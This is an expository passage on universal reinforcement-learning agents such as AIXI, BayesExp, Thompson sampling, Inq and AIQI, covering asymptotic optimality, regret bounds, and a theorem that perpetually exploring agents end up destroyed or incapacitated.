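A more patient agent explores for longer but still eventually stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, one try is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1/11. With 0.99, the threshold falls to 1/101, but after a failure at step 100 the chance of success is still too low to justify another try. With 0.999, the threshold is 1/1,001, and the agent stops trying after a failure at about step 1,000.

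### Orseau's argument

A different prior would keep this agent exploring for longer, so the example alone does not show that every Bayesian agent fails. Orseau's result covers every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments. Leike's version of the proof starts with an environment μ in which exploiting gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Exploring sends the agent on a detour with no reward that lasts until only 1/t of the agent's discount weight is left, where t is the step at which the detour starts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour that starts at step 1,000 lasts 688 steps.

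1. Suppose the agent explored infinitely often in μ. Each time it set out at step t, its true value would be at most 1/t, which shrinks to zero.
2. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. When setting out on later detours, it would therefore expect almost nothing from its own plan.
3. The environment μ is deterministic and predicts everything the agent sees with certainty, so its weight never falls below its starting weight w. Exploiting forever would therefore have an expected value of at least 0.5 × w.
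4. A Bayes-optimal agent does not choose a plan that it expects to be worth almost nothing when another is worth at least 0.5 × w. So it explores only finitely often in μ and stops for good after some step T.
5. Now take another environment that is identical to μ up to step T, but in which exploring afterward pays 1 at every step. It is computable because its program only has to include the number T. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never discovers the change.

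From then on the agent's value stays at 0.5 while the optimal value is 1, so the agent fails the strong condition, the condition in mean and the weak condition. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its current behaviour is good enough and that more exploration is not worth the expected loss of reward. It never rules out the environment with the change, but considers it too unlikely to justify another detour.

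Orseau's result is a more serious problem for AIXI than the dogmatic prior. A convincing definition of a natural computer might exclude dogmatic priors, but Orseau's result holds for every prior.

Sunehag and Hutter note that Bayesian agents can fall short even with finitely many deterministic candidate environments, all with positive weights. The earlier lever example shows why. The machine gives a reward of 0.5 per step until the agent pulls the lever, and then either 1 or 0 per step forever. An agent that gives the good outcome a probability of 0.4 values the pull at 0.4 per step, which is less than 0.5, so it never pulls. If the lever is good, the agent gets 0.5 less than it could at every step. Agents with an additional reason to explore can avoid this kind of failure.

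### When Bayesian agents do become optimal

Step 2 of Orseau's argument relies on a positive result about Bayesian agents. If the true environment μ is in the class, then for any policy π,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 with probability 1

on the histories that π produces in μ. An agent that follows π therefore learns what its own behaviour is worth. The dogmatic agent correctly learns that the left lever pays 0.02, but learns nothing about the value of the right one.

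Hutter's self-optimising theorem states when this knowledge is enough for optimal behaviour. In Leike's formulation, some policy π acts in the true environment μ and produces the history h. Suppose there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … such that, for every environment ν in the class,

V*(ν, h) − V(πₜ, ν, h) → 0 with probability 1

as t grows. Then the shortfall of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ also goes to zero on those histories. If the condition holds for every possible μ when the Bayes-optimal policy itself produces the history, that policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

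The proof uses the fact that the Bayes-optimal policy has at least as high a value in the mixture as πₜ. Its average shortfall, weighted by the agent's current beliefs, therefore has an upper bound that goes to zero under the condition. Since the weight of the true environment does not go to zero, the shortfall in that environment must.

Leike says the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's original statement did not make clear which policy produces the history. In the lever example, once the lever has been pulled, nothing the agent does matters, and the condition holds trivially. Until then, the lever could be good or bad. A policy that pulls it falls short by 0.5 if it is bad, and one that never pulls it falls short by 0.5 if it is good, so no sequence of policies can satisfy the condition. The theorem therefore does not apply to the histories that a Bayesian agent produces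 when it refuses to pull the lever.

The theorem does apply to ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. At any step, a policy could ignore everything it has learned and explore the whole environment again. Suppose this takes 10,000 steps and the weight of step t is 1/t². Exploring would use up half of the remaining weight if it started at step 10,000, but only 1% if it started at step 1,000,000. The loss shrinks to zero whatever happened before, so the condition holds on every history, including the Bayesian agent's own.

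Both restrictions matter. With a fixed horizon, a prior that predicts a long but temporary punishment can deter the agent, because the agent gives little weight to what happens after the punishment ends. AIXI's class also contains environments with traps, and Leike and Hutter state that the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments. The theorem therefore supports Bayesian agents that know they can recover from mistakes, but not the claim that AIXI is universally optimal.

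### Is it reasonable to stop exploring?

Failing to be asymptotically optimal may be sensible. Cohen and colleagues recount that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test such possibilities. AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues say "seems like reasonable behavior".

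This is a good defence of AIXI when exploration can be fatal and the agent's beliefs about the danger are accurate. An agent with one life should not risk it for a tiny chance of improvement. Even in the numerical example, where a failed try loses only one step's reward, stopping is the best choice given what the agent believes.

But the same defence applies to the dogmatic agent, which also refuses to explore because it expects disaster. The child had good evidence about what happens to people who fall, whereas the dogmatic agent has no evidence about the other lever. Both refusals are still Bayes-optimal, because Bayes optimality only requires an action to be best under the agent's prior, however unreasonable that prior is.

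In the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why researchers should not just adopt Bayes optimality, if it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring. The reply was that one can say little about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because that depends on the prior, and almost any policy is Bayes optimal under some universal prior. Anyone who relies on Bayes optimality to keep an agent safe must therefore choose a prior that is already roughly right about what is dangerous.

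## Which agents eventually act optimally in every computable environment?

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best value still available to it. AIXI does not meet this standard, because it eventually stops exploring and can miss a later change in its environment. To meet it, an agent has to keep exploring all its life, but rarely enough that the reward it gives up becomes negligible. Several agents do this in very large classes of environments, with guarantees that differ in strength and depend on how far ahead the agents look.

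### Why short experiments are not enough

A machine has a button and a crank. Each press of the button gives a reward of 0.5. In one environment the crank is broken and never gives a reward. In the others, someone repairs it at some step T, and from then on 29 unrewarded turns in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further turn. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar environment, in which the unrewarded run uses up a quarter of the agent's discount weight. This takes 29 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. Once the crank works, starting to turn it has a value of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for pressing the button.

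The agent can find out whether the crank works only by completing a run of 29 turns. It has to keep repeating the run, since the crank may be repaired after its latest attempt. Leike's general rule is that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often for an entire effective horizon.

Every deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, fails under this rule. If the crank is broken and the policy tests it infinitely often, the agent is certain to go 29 steps without reward at the start of each test. Its value at that point is at most 0.37, about 0.13 below optimal. If the policy stops testing for good, as AIXI does, it misses any later repair, and its value is then about 0.25 below optimal at every step. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, at least if the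 discount function is computable.

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can run tests that sacrifice reward if they take up a vanishing share of its life, but a very farsighted agent cannot keep them that short. If the weight of step t is 1/(t(t + 1)), half of the remaining weight falls within the next t steps, so a worthwhile test may have to last as long as the agent has already lived. Such a test, begun at step 1,000, would end at step 2,000 and take up half of the agent's life so far. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this discount function no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. In 2013, Lattimore extended the result to every discount function whose effective horizon, for some tolerance, does not become a vanishing fraction of the agent's age.

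A third result is that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in every computable environment. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy would choose and 1 for any other, so the policy gets no reward there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, add that a simple change to the argument rules out strong optimality for computable policies that use randomness. Agents that succeed in the full class therefore cannot be run exactly on any computer, and neither can AIXI.

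A randomized agent can avoid the first result, because its probability of exploring can shrink to zero while it still explores infinitely often. The obvious method is to take an exploratory action at step t with probability 1/t. The agent then keeps taking single exploratory actions forever, but it eventually stops taking many in a row. The probability of three in a row starting at step t is about 1/t³. From step 1,000 onward, the expected number of such runs is about 1/2,000,000, so the agent will almost certainly never complete another run of three, let alone a run of 29.

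A probability that fades more slowly, such as 1/log t, would produce runs of every length forever. But if the crank accepts a new run only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the probability of exploring at step 2ᵏ is about 1.44/k, and the probability of exploring twice in a row is about 2/k². The probabilities of exploring twice in a row have a finite sum, so the agent eventually stops making accepted runs of two or more steps. An agent whose probability of exploring fades on a fixed schedule will therefore miss opportunities that arise rarely enough.

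### Exploring in bursts

Lattimore and Hutter's own agent explores in bursts of random actions. It has a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t it begins a burst with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts about log t steps. The bursts become rarer but longer, so they eventually outlast any fixed horizon. On average, the agent explores for about 95 of its first million steps. With geometric discounting, it is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment.

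However, testing a crank through random actions is very slow. The probability that 29 consecutive random choices between button and crank are all turns of the crank is one in 537 million. If the agent relied on chance alone, it would typically need a number of steps with about 20,000 digits to complete one test.

Lattimore's later agent, BayesExp, chooses its experiments deliberately. It measures how much it can expect to learn from a course of action by the expected information gain, which is the amount by which the action should reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in. This differs from seeking surprise. A screen of random noise is always surprising but has nothing to teach, and an agent that sought surprise could watch it forever. BayesExp also uses a threshold ε that falls slowly to zero as the agent ages. At each decision it does the following:

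1. Find the policy with the highest expected information gain over the effective horizon for tolerance ε.
2. If that gain is greater than ε, follow the policy for the whole horizon, ignoring reward.
3. Otherwise, take one Bayes-optimal action.

The agent can do this because it has a limited amount to learn. In the three-tile maze described earlier, the starting beliefs of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 contain 1.5 bits of uncertainty. If every exploration phase gains more than 0.01 bits on average, the agent can expect at most 150 of them. With a discount factor of 0.99, each phase lasts 459 steps, so the expected total is at most 68,850 steps. A lower threshold allows more phases and makes each one longer. The guarantee therefore requires that the effective horizon divided by the threshold grow more slowly than the agent's age. Under this condition, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable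 class of environments, including random ones. A suitable threshold exists whenever the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

### Exploring through optimism

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, consider phases of pure exploration irrational. Suppose one option is known to return between 0 and 0.3, and another between 0.7 and 0.8. The first is more uncertain, so an agent that wants only information may choose it, although its best case is worse than the other's worst case. An optimistic agent compares best cases, so it would choose a third option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over either of these.

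As in the authors' earlier work, the agents act as if they were in the most promising of a finite set of candidate environments, and discard candidates that the results contradict. In random environments, they also discard candidates that have become implausible. If the full class of environments is infinite, they add new candidates from time to time.

In a finite class of deterministic environments, the number of errors is at most proportional to the number of environments. This bound is weak for a class as large as the 70 billion layouts of a six-by-six maze. Sunehag and Hutter improve it by building environments out of "laws", each of which predicts only part of what the agent perceives. Two laws per tile, one for each kind of tile, would generate every layout of that maze. The bound would then grow with the number of laws, which is 72, rather than the number of layouts.

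For infinite classes, the bound depends on how quickly the agent adds candidates. These agents choose deterministically, so they cannot be strongly optimal in every computable environment.

### Thompson sampling

An agent can also explore by acting on a guess. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for problems like choosing between slot machines. In the version that Leike analyses, the agent repeats two steps:

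1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the agent's current beliefs.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for a whole effective horizon, using a tolerance that falls slowly to zero.

Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The environments may be stochastic, and the proof doesn't restrict how fast the horizon grows. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal too, but Leike leaves open whether it is.

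To explain why the method works, Leike divides the candidates into three groups:

- **Good candidates** have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment. The agent loses little by drawing one.
- **Candidates that promise too much** lead the agent to expect more reward than it can get. When it follows their policies, the disappointing results lower their weight.
- **Candidates that promise too little** may survive when the agent follows their policies, because the true environment may pay exactly what they predict. They lose weight when the agent draws a good candidate and earns more than they allow for.

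If the crank is broken, the candidates in which it works predict too much reward, and 29 fruitless turns rule out all those in which the repair should already have happened. If the crank works, the "broken" candidate predicts too little reward. Pressing the button can never rule it out, but acting on a correct guess will. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing good candidates until those that predict too much or too little reward have almost no weight left.

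This reasoning is easy to make precise for deterministic environments. In random ones, poor results may just be bad luck, so Leike's full proof instead shows that the candidates the agent still believes in converge on the same predictions about the results of its own behaviour.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each environment it draws. Leike's example is a two-step version of the crank. Suppose the detour leads nowhere, but the agent has drawn an environment in which it leads to a reward. After the first step, the best policy would turn back, but the agent is certain to continue. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is then about 0.005 below the optimum. With a 29-turn crank, the shortfall after the first turn is about 0.12. Such moments become rare enough for optimality in mean, but with probability 1 they keep happening, and the shortfall does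 not shrink. Leike expects that drawing a new environment at every step could give strong optimality under strong assumptions about discounting, but considers this very inefficient.

An agent that eventually acts optimally can also lose a lot of reward first. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.999, and exactly one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first lever and loses 0.1 over 100 steps compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling, even if it draws a new candidate at every step, tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50. It then gains 0.001 per step over the Bayesian agent and needs about 50,000 steps to catch up.

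### Exploring without commitment

Until 2019, nobody knew whether any agent could be strongly optimal in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues showed that their agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), achieves this if its effective horizon stays below a fixed limit for each tolerance, as it does with geometric discounting.

Inq considers "expeditions", which are plans of m steps chosen to maximise expected information gain. At each step it works out the best expedition of every length that could start now, along with those that would already be under way if they had started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

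min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain of the expedition }

where η is a constant that sets how strongly information attracts the agent. With the remaining probability, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term in the braces keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition. For an expedition of three steps, the probability of each action is at most 1/36, so the probability of choosing that expedition three times in a row is at most one in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues admit that this may seem inefficient. But an agent that committed to long expeditions would repeatedly reach points where, like the Thompson sampler, it was certain to waste its next steps.

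The proof runs as follows:

1. Inq's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain.
2. While an expedition still promises information, Inq has some chance of completing it. The promised information cannot stay high forever, because Inq would keep collecting it.
3. The expected gain of every expedition therefore shrinks to zero, and so does the total probability of exploring.
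4. If even the most informative expedition has almost nothing to teach, Inq's predictions must be nearly correct for every course of action of that length, including those it does not take.
5. Inq then almost always takes the action that is best according to nearly correct predictions, so its value approaches the optimum.

This also explains why Inq succeeds where exploration scheduled by time fails. If the crank accepts a run only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the information in an untested run is still available at the next opportunity, and Inq's incentive to test it does not shrink just because time has passed.

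Step 4 covers a horizon of any fixed number of steps. If the horizon kept growing, it might grow faster than the agent could learn about increasingly distant consequences. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class, but leave the question open.

### Agents that predict their own returns

The agents described so far all learn about their environment by weighing or eliminating candidate models of it. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns directly which actions lead to reward, without a model of how the environment works.

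*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of AIXI's planning with learning. AIXI plans by searching for the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own future actions, using a weighted mixture of policies that it updates as it observes what it does, and chooses the best next action given that prediction. It still needs AIXI's mixture of environments to predict the results of its actions, so it is not model-free.

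Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches that of AIXI. They assume that the agent's own policy is in its class of policies and that it is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that it falls not much further short of optimal value after actions it neglects than after actions it takes. They conjecture that the second condition holds except in exotic cases. Even if both conditions hold, an agent that comes to match AIXI shares AIXI's failure to explore.

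*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), the first model-free agent with an optimality guarantee for the general problem. For each available action, AIQI predicts its own return, which is the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes that action now and then follows its usual policy. It does not predict observations. It uses Bayes' rule to weigh candidate methods for predicting returns.

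AIQI learns the true return of an action only H steps later, so it runs N predictors in rotation, where N is at least H. Each predictor handles every Nth step, so the outcome of its last forecast is available before it makes the next one. At each step, AIQI chooses a random action with a small fixed probability τ and otherwise chooses the action with the highest predicted return.

Suppose the designer wants AIQI, with a discount factor of 0.99, to eventually stay within 0.1 of the optimal value with probability 1. By Kim and Lee's formulas, it is enough to predict returns over 917 steps to the nearest 0.0001, rotate 1,307 predictors and choose a random action once in 10,000 steps. The shortfall from the optimal value never vanishes, because the random actions never stop. The proof covers geometric discounting and discount functions that decay faster.

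The main assumption is a grain of truth, which means that each predictor's class must contain the correct rule for the returns AIQI will actually receive. Those returns depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its predictions, so the assumption is circular in a way that AIXI's is not. Theorists can satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it, and sometimes answers at random to avoid paradox. The assumption is standard in this field, but it makes AIQI no easier to build than AIXI.

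Kim and Lee prove that when another policy generates the history, AIQI can fail in cases where AIXI would learn to act optimally. AIQI learns how well that other policy does after each action, which may be a poor guide to what AIQI itself could achieve. They also use their method to repair Self-AIXI. With a small fixed rate of random exploration, the repaired agent comes within a chosen tolerance of optimal without the "sensible off-policy" condition.

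### When optimality leads to low regret

Leike proves a theorem that connects asymptotic optimality with regret. An agent has sublinear regret in an environment if it meets three conditions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in that environment.
- The environment is recoverable, so the lasting cost of past mistakes shrinks to zero as the agent ages.
- Every step has a positive discount weight, the weights never increase, and the effective horizon becomes a vanishing fraction of the agent's age.

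The first condition means that the agent eventually gets almost all the value still available to it. The second means that this is almost as much as an agent with no past mistakes could get. The third lets Leike turn a statement about discounted value into one about total reward. For example, if the discounting gave some step no weight, an optimal agent might throw away its reward at that step.

Suppose that from step t₀ onward, the expected discounted gap between the agent and its best rival stays below ε. Leike's proof then gives

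regret over m steps ≤ t₀ + ε × (m − t₀ + 1) + H × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

where H is the effective horizon at step m for tolerance ε. With a discount factor of 0.99, an ε of 0.01 and a million steps, the regret is at most about t₀ + 10,500.

Without recoverability, the argument breaks down at the second condition: an agent in hell is asymptotically optimal but has linear regret.

| Agent | Asymptotic guarantee | Condition on the effective horizon | Regret in recoverable environments |
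|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Weak | Vanishing fraction of the agent's age | Not covered by the theorem |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | None | Sublinear, if the horizon is a vanishing fraction of the agent's age |
| Inq | Strong | Bounded | Sublinear |
| AIQI | Strong, within a tolerance ε | Geometric discounting or faster decay | In the long run, at most about ε per step |

The theorem is more useful for Thompson sampling than for Inq, although Inq has the stronger guarantee. Inq needs a bounded horizon, under which even an ordinary warehouse may not be recoverable. Thompson sampling also allows a slowly growing horizon, which makes the warehouse recoverable.

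### How long the agents take to learn

None of the guarantees for the class of all computable environments gives a rate of convergence. In the regret bound, t₀ could be any size, and no single limit on it could hold for the whole class. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next bit in a sequence, and the sequence begins with an arbitrary string of n bits. The class contains an environment for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings, and no agent can guess more than half the bits correctly on average across them. For any n, some environment therefore keeps the agent far from optimal for about n steps. Finite error bounds like Sunehag and Hutter's are possible because they apply to much smaller classes.

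The proofs give little reason to expect these agents to become optimal quickly. With the settings above, AIQI's proof relies on random choices being able to produce any sequence of 391 actions. If there are two actions to choose from, the probability of a particular sequence may be as low as 0.00005³⁹¹, which has more than 1,600 zeros after the decimal point.

Computable approximations can still learn quickly in small classes of environments. Aslanides and colleagues compared several of these agents in simulated mazes, and Cohen and colleagues added Inq under the same conventions. Each maze had one dispenser, which worked like the one in the three-tile example. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99, planned six steps ahead and simulated 600 possible futures per decision. Cohen and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

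Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well in mazes of 10 by 10 tiles. In 20 by 20 mazes, Inq and BayesExp still performed similarly, but Thompson sampling fell behind. Cohen and colleagues think this happened because the Thompson sampler often sampled an environment in which the dispenser was more than six steps away, so its planner found no reward within reach and moved at random. The other two agents always had a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tile.

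These experiments are better evidence about the exploration methods than about the theorems. The planners looked only six steps ahead, which covers about 6% of the total discount weight at a discount factor of 0.99, so they ignored most of what the ideal agents would consider. Mistakes in the mazes were also recoverable, since an agent that went the wrong way lost only time.

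## Does exploring enough to be optimal destroy the agent?

An asymptotically optimal agent never stops exploring. In the mazes described so far, this took only time, but it is dangerous where some experiments are fatal. Cohen and colleagues proved in a 2020 paper that, under one assumption about the environment, an agent that is sure to become optimal in every computable environment ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer cause its own destruction.

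### An event happens or moves out of reach

The theorem covers events of every kind, and destruction is only the most striking one. An event is a set of complete, endless histories, such as all those in which a robot is wrecked at some point. An event E is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a situation that keeps recurring forever and that a program could recognise from the history,
- a plan, meaning a computable policy that never chooses at random,
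- a number of steps k, and
- a probability ε greater than zero,

such that whenever the agent is in that situation, following the plan for k steps would make E happen with a probability greater than ε. If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible.

Suppose a warehouse robot keeps passing an open stairwell. If it turns toward the stairwell and drives forward for two steps, it has a slightly more than 1% chance of falling and being wrecked. Otherwise a railing stops it and it rolls back. The situation is "beside the stairwell", the plan is "turn and drive forward", k is 3 and ε is 1%. If the robot never stops passing the stairwell and the risk remains, its destruction is accessible infinitely often.

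The assumption about the environment is called No Heaven. It requires that the agent's value in the true environment μ never approaches the maximum:

limsup V(π, μ, h) < 1 with probability 1, as t → ∞

Here limsup is the highest level that the value keeps coming arbitrarily close to in the long run. The assumption still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 that receives a reward of 1 on every second step and 0 on the others has a value of about 0.5. The assumption fails only if the agent can get nearly the maximum reward for nearly its whole effective horizon. An operator could arrange this by giving the agent the maximum reward forever, and an agent that recognised this could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues remark that this would basically amount to freezing the agent's policy.

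Given No Heaven, their theorem has two versions:

- **Strong:** if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1, E happens or becomes inaccessible.
- **Weak:** if the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1, E happens or stops being regularly accessible.

"Regularly" means the recurring situation takes up a share of the agent's time that does not shrink to zero. A robot that spends 5% of its steps beside the stairwell is in danger under both versions. If it passes the stairwell only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it is in danger only under the strong version.

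### Why the agent has to try everything

The main step in the proof is Cohen and colleagues' Try Everything Lemma. In any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often. The lemma is proved by contradiction, and the robot example can illustrate the argument.

1. Suppose that the robot keeps passing the stairwell forever but turns toward the doorway exactly seven times in its life.
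2. Take a second environment that is identical to the real one until the robot turns for the eighth time. From then on, every reward is 1. This environment is computable, because it needs only a copy of the real one, a test for "beside the stairwell" and a counter that goes up to eight.
3. The robot never makes the eighth turn, so it has exactly the same experiences in both environments. By the No Heaven Assumption, its value eventually stays below 1 by some margin. Say it never again exceeds 0.8.
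4. In the second environment, turning would be worth 1 on every pass. The robot therefore falls short by at least 0.2 infinitely often, so it is not strongly optimal there. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable environment.
5. The same argument rules out every other finite number of turns. Each has probability zero, and so do all of them together. With probability 1, the robot turns toward the doorway infinitely often.
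6. Now suppose that it follows the turn with a step forward exactly seven times. It still makes the turn infinitely often, so it is infinitely often one step short of an eighth completed attempt. In another computable environment, that step would lead to maximum reward forever, and the same contradiction follows. Repeating the argument covers plans of three steps, four steps and so on.

Orseau used a similar pair of environments to prove that AIXI lacks the optimality guarantee. The proof here uses its pair to show that an agent with the guarantee must try every plan.

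The published proof of the weak version has a gap when a plan takes more than one step. It shows that a weakly optimal agent cannot regularly be one step short of heaven, then concludes that the agent is there only finitely often. This does not follow, because the agent could be there infinitely often but at ever rarer moments. Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.1 earns 0.5 for action a and 0 for action b, and choosing b twice in a row wrecks it. Even if a second b led to heaven, choosing the first would be worth only 0.1, so the robot loses nothing by sticking to a. It can try a single b at random, ever rarer moments and always go back to a, changing its strategy only if something unexpected happens. This strategy can be weakly optimal without the robot ever choosing b twice in a row.

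The weak version does hold for disasters that a single action can cause. The gap also makes little difference to the agents that theorists have proposed. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the lemma, even in environments where the No Heaven Assumption fails. AIQI, which came later, takes random actions at a fixed rate, so in any recurring situation it will eventually perform every short sequence of actions, and do so repeatedly.

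### From repeated trials to certain disaster

The rest of the proof is short. If destruction stays accessible, the agent carries out the dangerous plan infinitely often, and each attempt has more than an ε chance of destroying it. After n attempts that do not overlap, its chance of survival is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

which shrinks to zero as n grows. With a 1% risk per attempt, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts, about 0.7% of surviving 500, and 0.004% of surviving 1,000. A risk ten times smaller only delays the outcome, since the chance of surviving 5,000 attempts at 0.1% each is again about 0.7%.

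The calculation depends on the risk staying above some fixed level. Suppose instead that the warehouse staff keep improving the railing, so that the risk is 1% on the first attempt, a quarter of that on the second, a ninth of it on the third, and so on. The robot could then make attempts forever and still have a 98.4% chance of never falling.

Researchers already knew that agents designed to have sublinear regret in environments without traps will fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker standard, requires enough exploration to be fatal.

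### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no time limit, because the lemma guarantees infinitely many attempts but does not limit the gaps between them. If the robot made them at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the 500th would come at a step whose number has 501 digits, long after any real robot would have worn out.

Approximate versions of these agents can still come to harm early where dangers are common. Cohen and colleagues ran Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in mazes of 10 by 10 tiles, where each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. This is expected when about one tile in five has a trap, and the experiment doesn't show how long such agents would last where dangers are rarer.

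Under the theorem, the agent can also survive if its destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because a person or an autopilot that could not reach any fatal situation would lack many ordinary abilities. They note that psychiatric hospitals treat even a pen as giving a patient the capacity for self-destruction. They do not call a chess program incapacitated, since it never had that capacity.

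The word "incapacitated" sounds worse than some of the cases it covers. The improving railing makes destruction inaccessible in the formal sense, because the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε, but the robot can still do its job. An agent that moved into a well-protected building, or made reliable copies of itself, might also count as incapacitated. But an agent that explores without knowing what is dangerous has no particular reason to reach such safety before it has an accident.

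Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. It could mean that every later reward is 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it perceives. Each definition has awkward cases. For example, if an agent has a copy continue its work on another machine, the original may receive only empty observations, but on some views of personal identity the agent still exists. The theorem applies to every event, so it holds under any definition of destruction.

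### Does prior knowledge remove the danger?

The lemma relies on environments that nobody takes seriously, such as one in which an eighth trip toward the stairwell leads to endless reward. People do quite well without testing whether the laws of physics might change tomorrow, so a natural objection is that a realistic agent would also dismiss such possibilities.

Whether this reply works depends on how the agent uses its knowledge. Giving the absurd environments very little weight is not enough, because asymptotic optimality does not depend on the agent's prior. Even if the robot assigns probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the environment with the lucky eighth trip, it must eventually make that trip, or it will remain suboptimal in that environment forever.

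The agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by excluding such environments. Its guarantee then covers only the remaining environments, and the proof fails if none of them rewards the dangerous plan. This is sensible for a warehouse robot whose designers already know that stairs are dangerous. It is harder for an agent that has to deal with things nobody understands yet, such as a new chemical or an unfamiliar machine, where the best and worst outcomes may both be possible. Such an agent has to give up some knowledge, and perhaps some reward, or accept some risk of disaster.

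Prior knowledge can also make some exploration safe. Someone who tries an unfamiliar dish in a restaurant doesn't know whether it will taste good, but is confident that it won't be fatal. An agent could explore in the same way if it knew which untried actions might cause permanent harm. As in the lever example, that knowledge would have to come from outside its own experiments.

The reply therefore successfully defends realistic agents, but not the ideal behind universal agents. That ideal was attractive because an agent could start with almost no assumptions and still be guaranteed to end up acting optimally. No agent can have that guarantee and also survive in a world that stays dangerous.

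### Did the ergodicity assumption mislead the field?

Cohen and colleagues argue that the usual assumption of ergodicity "may have led us entirely astray" in preparing agents to explore dangerous environments safely. They contrast it with the assumption that measurement errors follow a bell curve. An algorithm designed for bell-curve errors usually performs only slightly worse on real ones, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a real environment, because the assumption of ergodicity excludes catastrophe.

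They also expect the problem to persist as AI improves, because their proof covers any agent, however capable, that cannot rule out a computable environment in advance. If the problem arose only in small, fully observable environments, better engineering might remove it, as it may remove car crashes from automated driving.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) similarly observe, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, that most learning algorithms with formal regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent may ask a mentor for help, but Plaut et al. prove that in general any algorithm either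 asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

Two independent groups reached much the same conclusion in different ways, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to universal agents. Neither result shows that work on ergodic environments was wasted, and Cohen and colleagues grant that assuming ergodicity has produced useful designs. Their review also lists many earlier attempts to make exploration safer, so part of the field had already noticed the problem. The criticism is strongest against anyone who expects an exploration method whose guarantee assumes ergodicity to be merely less efficient in a world with traps.

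Later work has looked for weaker assumptions under which learning is safe. Plaut and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent with a mentor can earn high reward and gradually stop needing help in an unknown environment with irreversible mistakes, if it can transfer what it learns between similar situations. This does not contradict the destruction theorem, because the result depends on both the mentor and the transfer. Cohen and colleagues also proposed an agent, Mentee, that leaves its exploring to a mentor.

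### Death as missing probability

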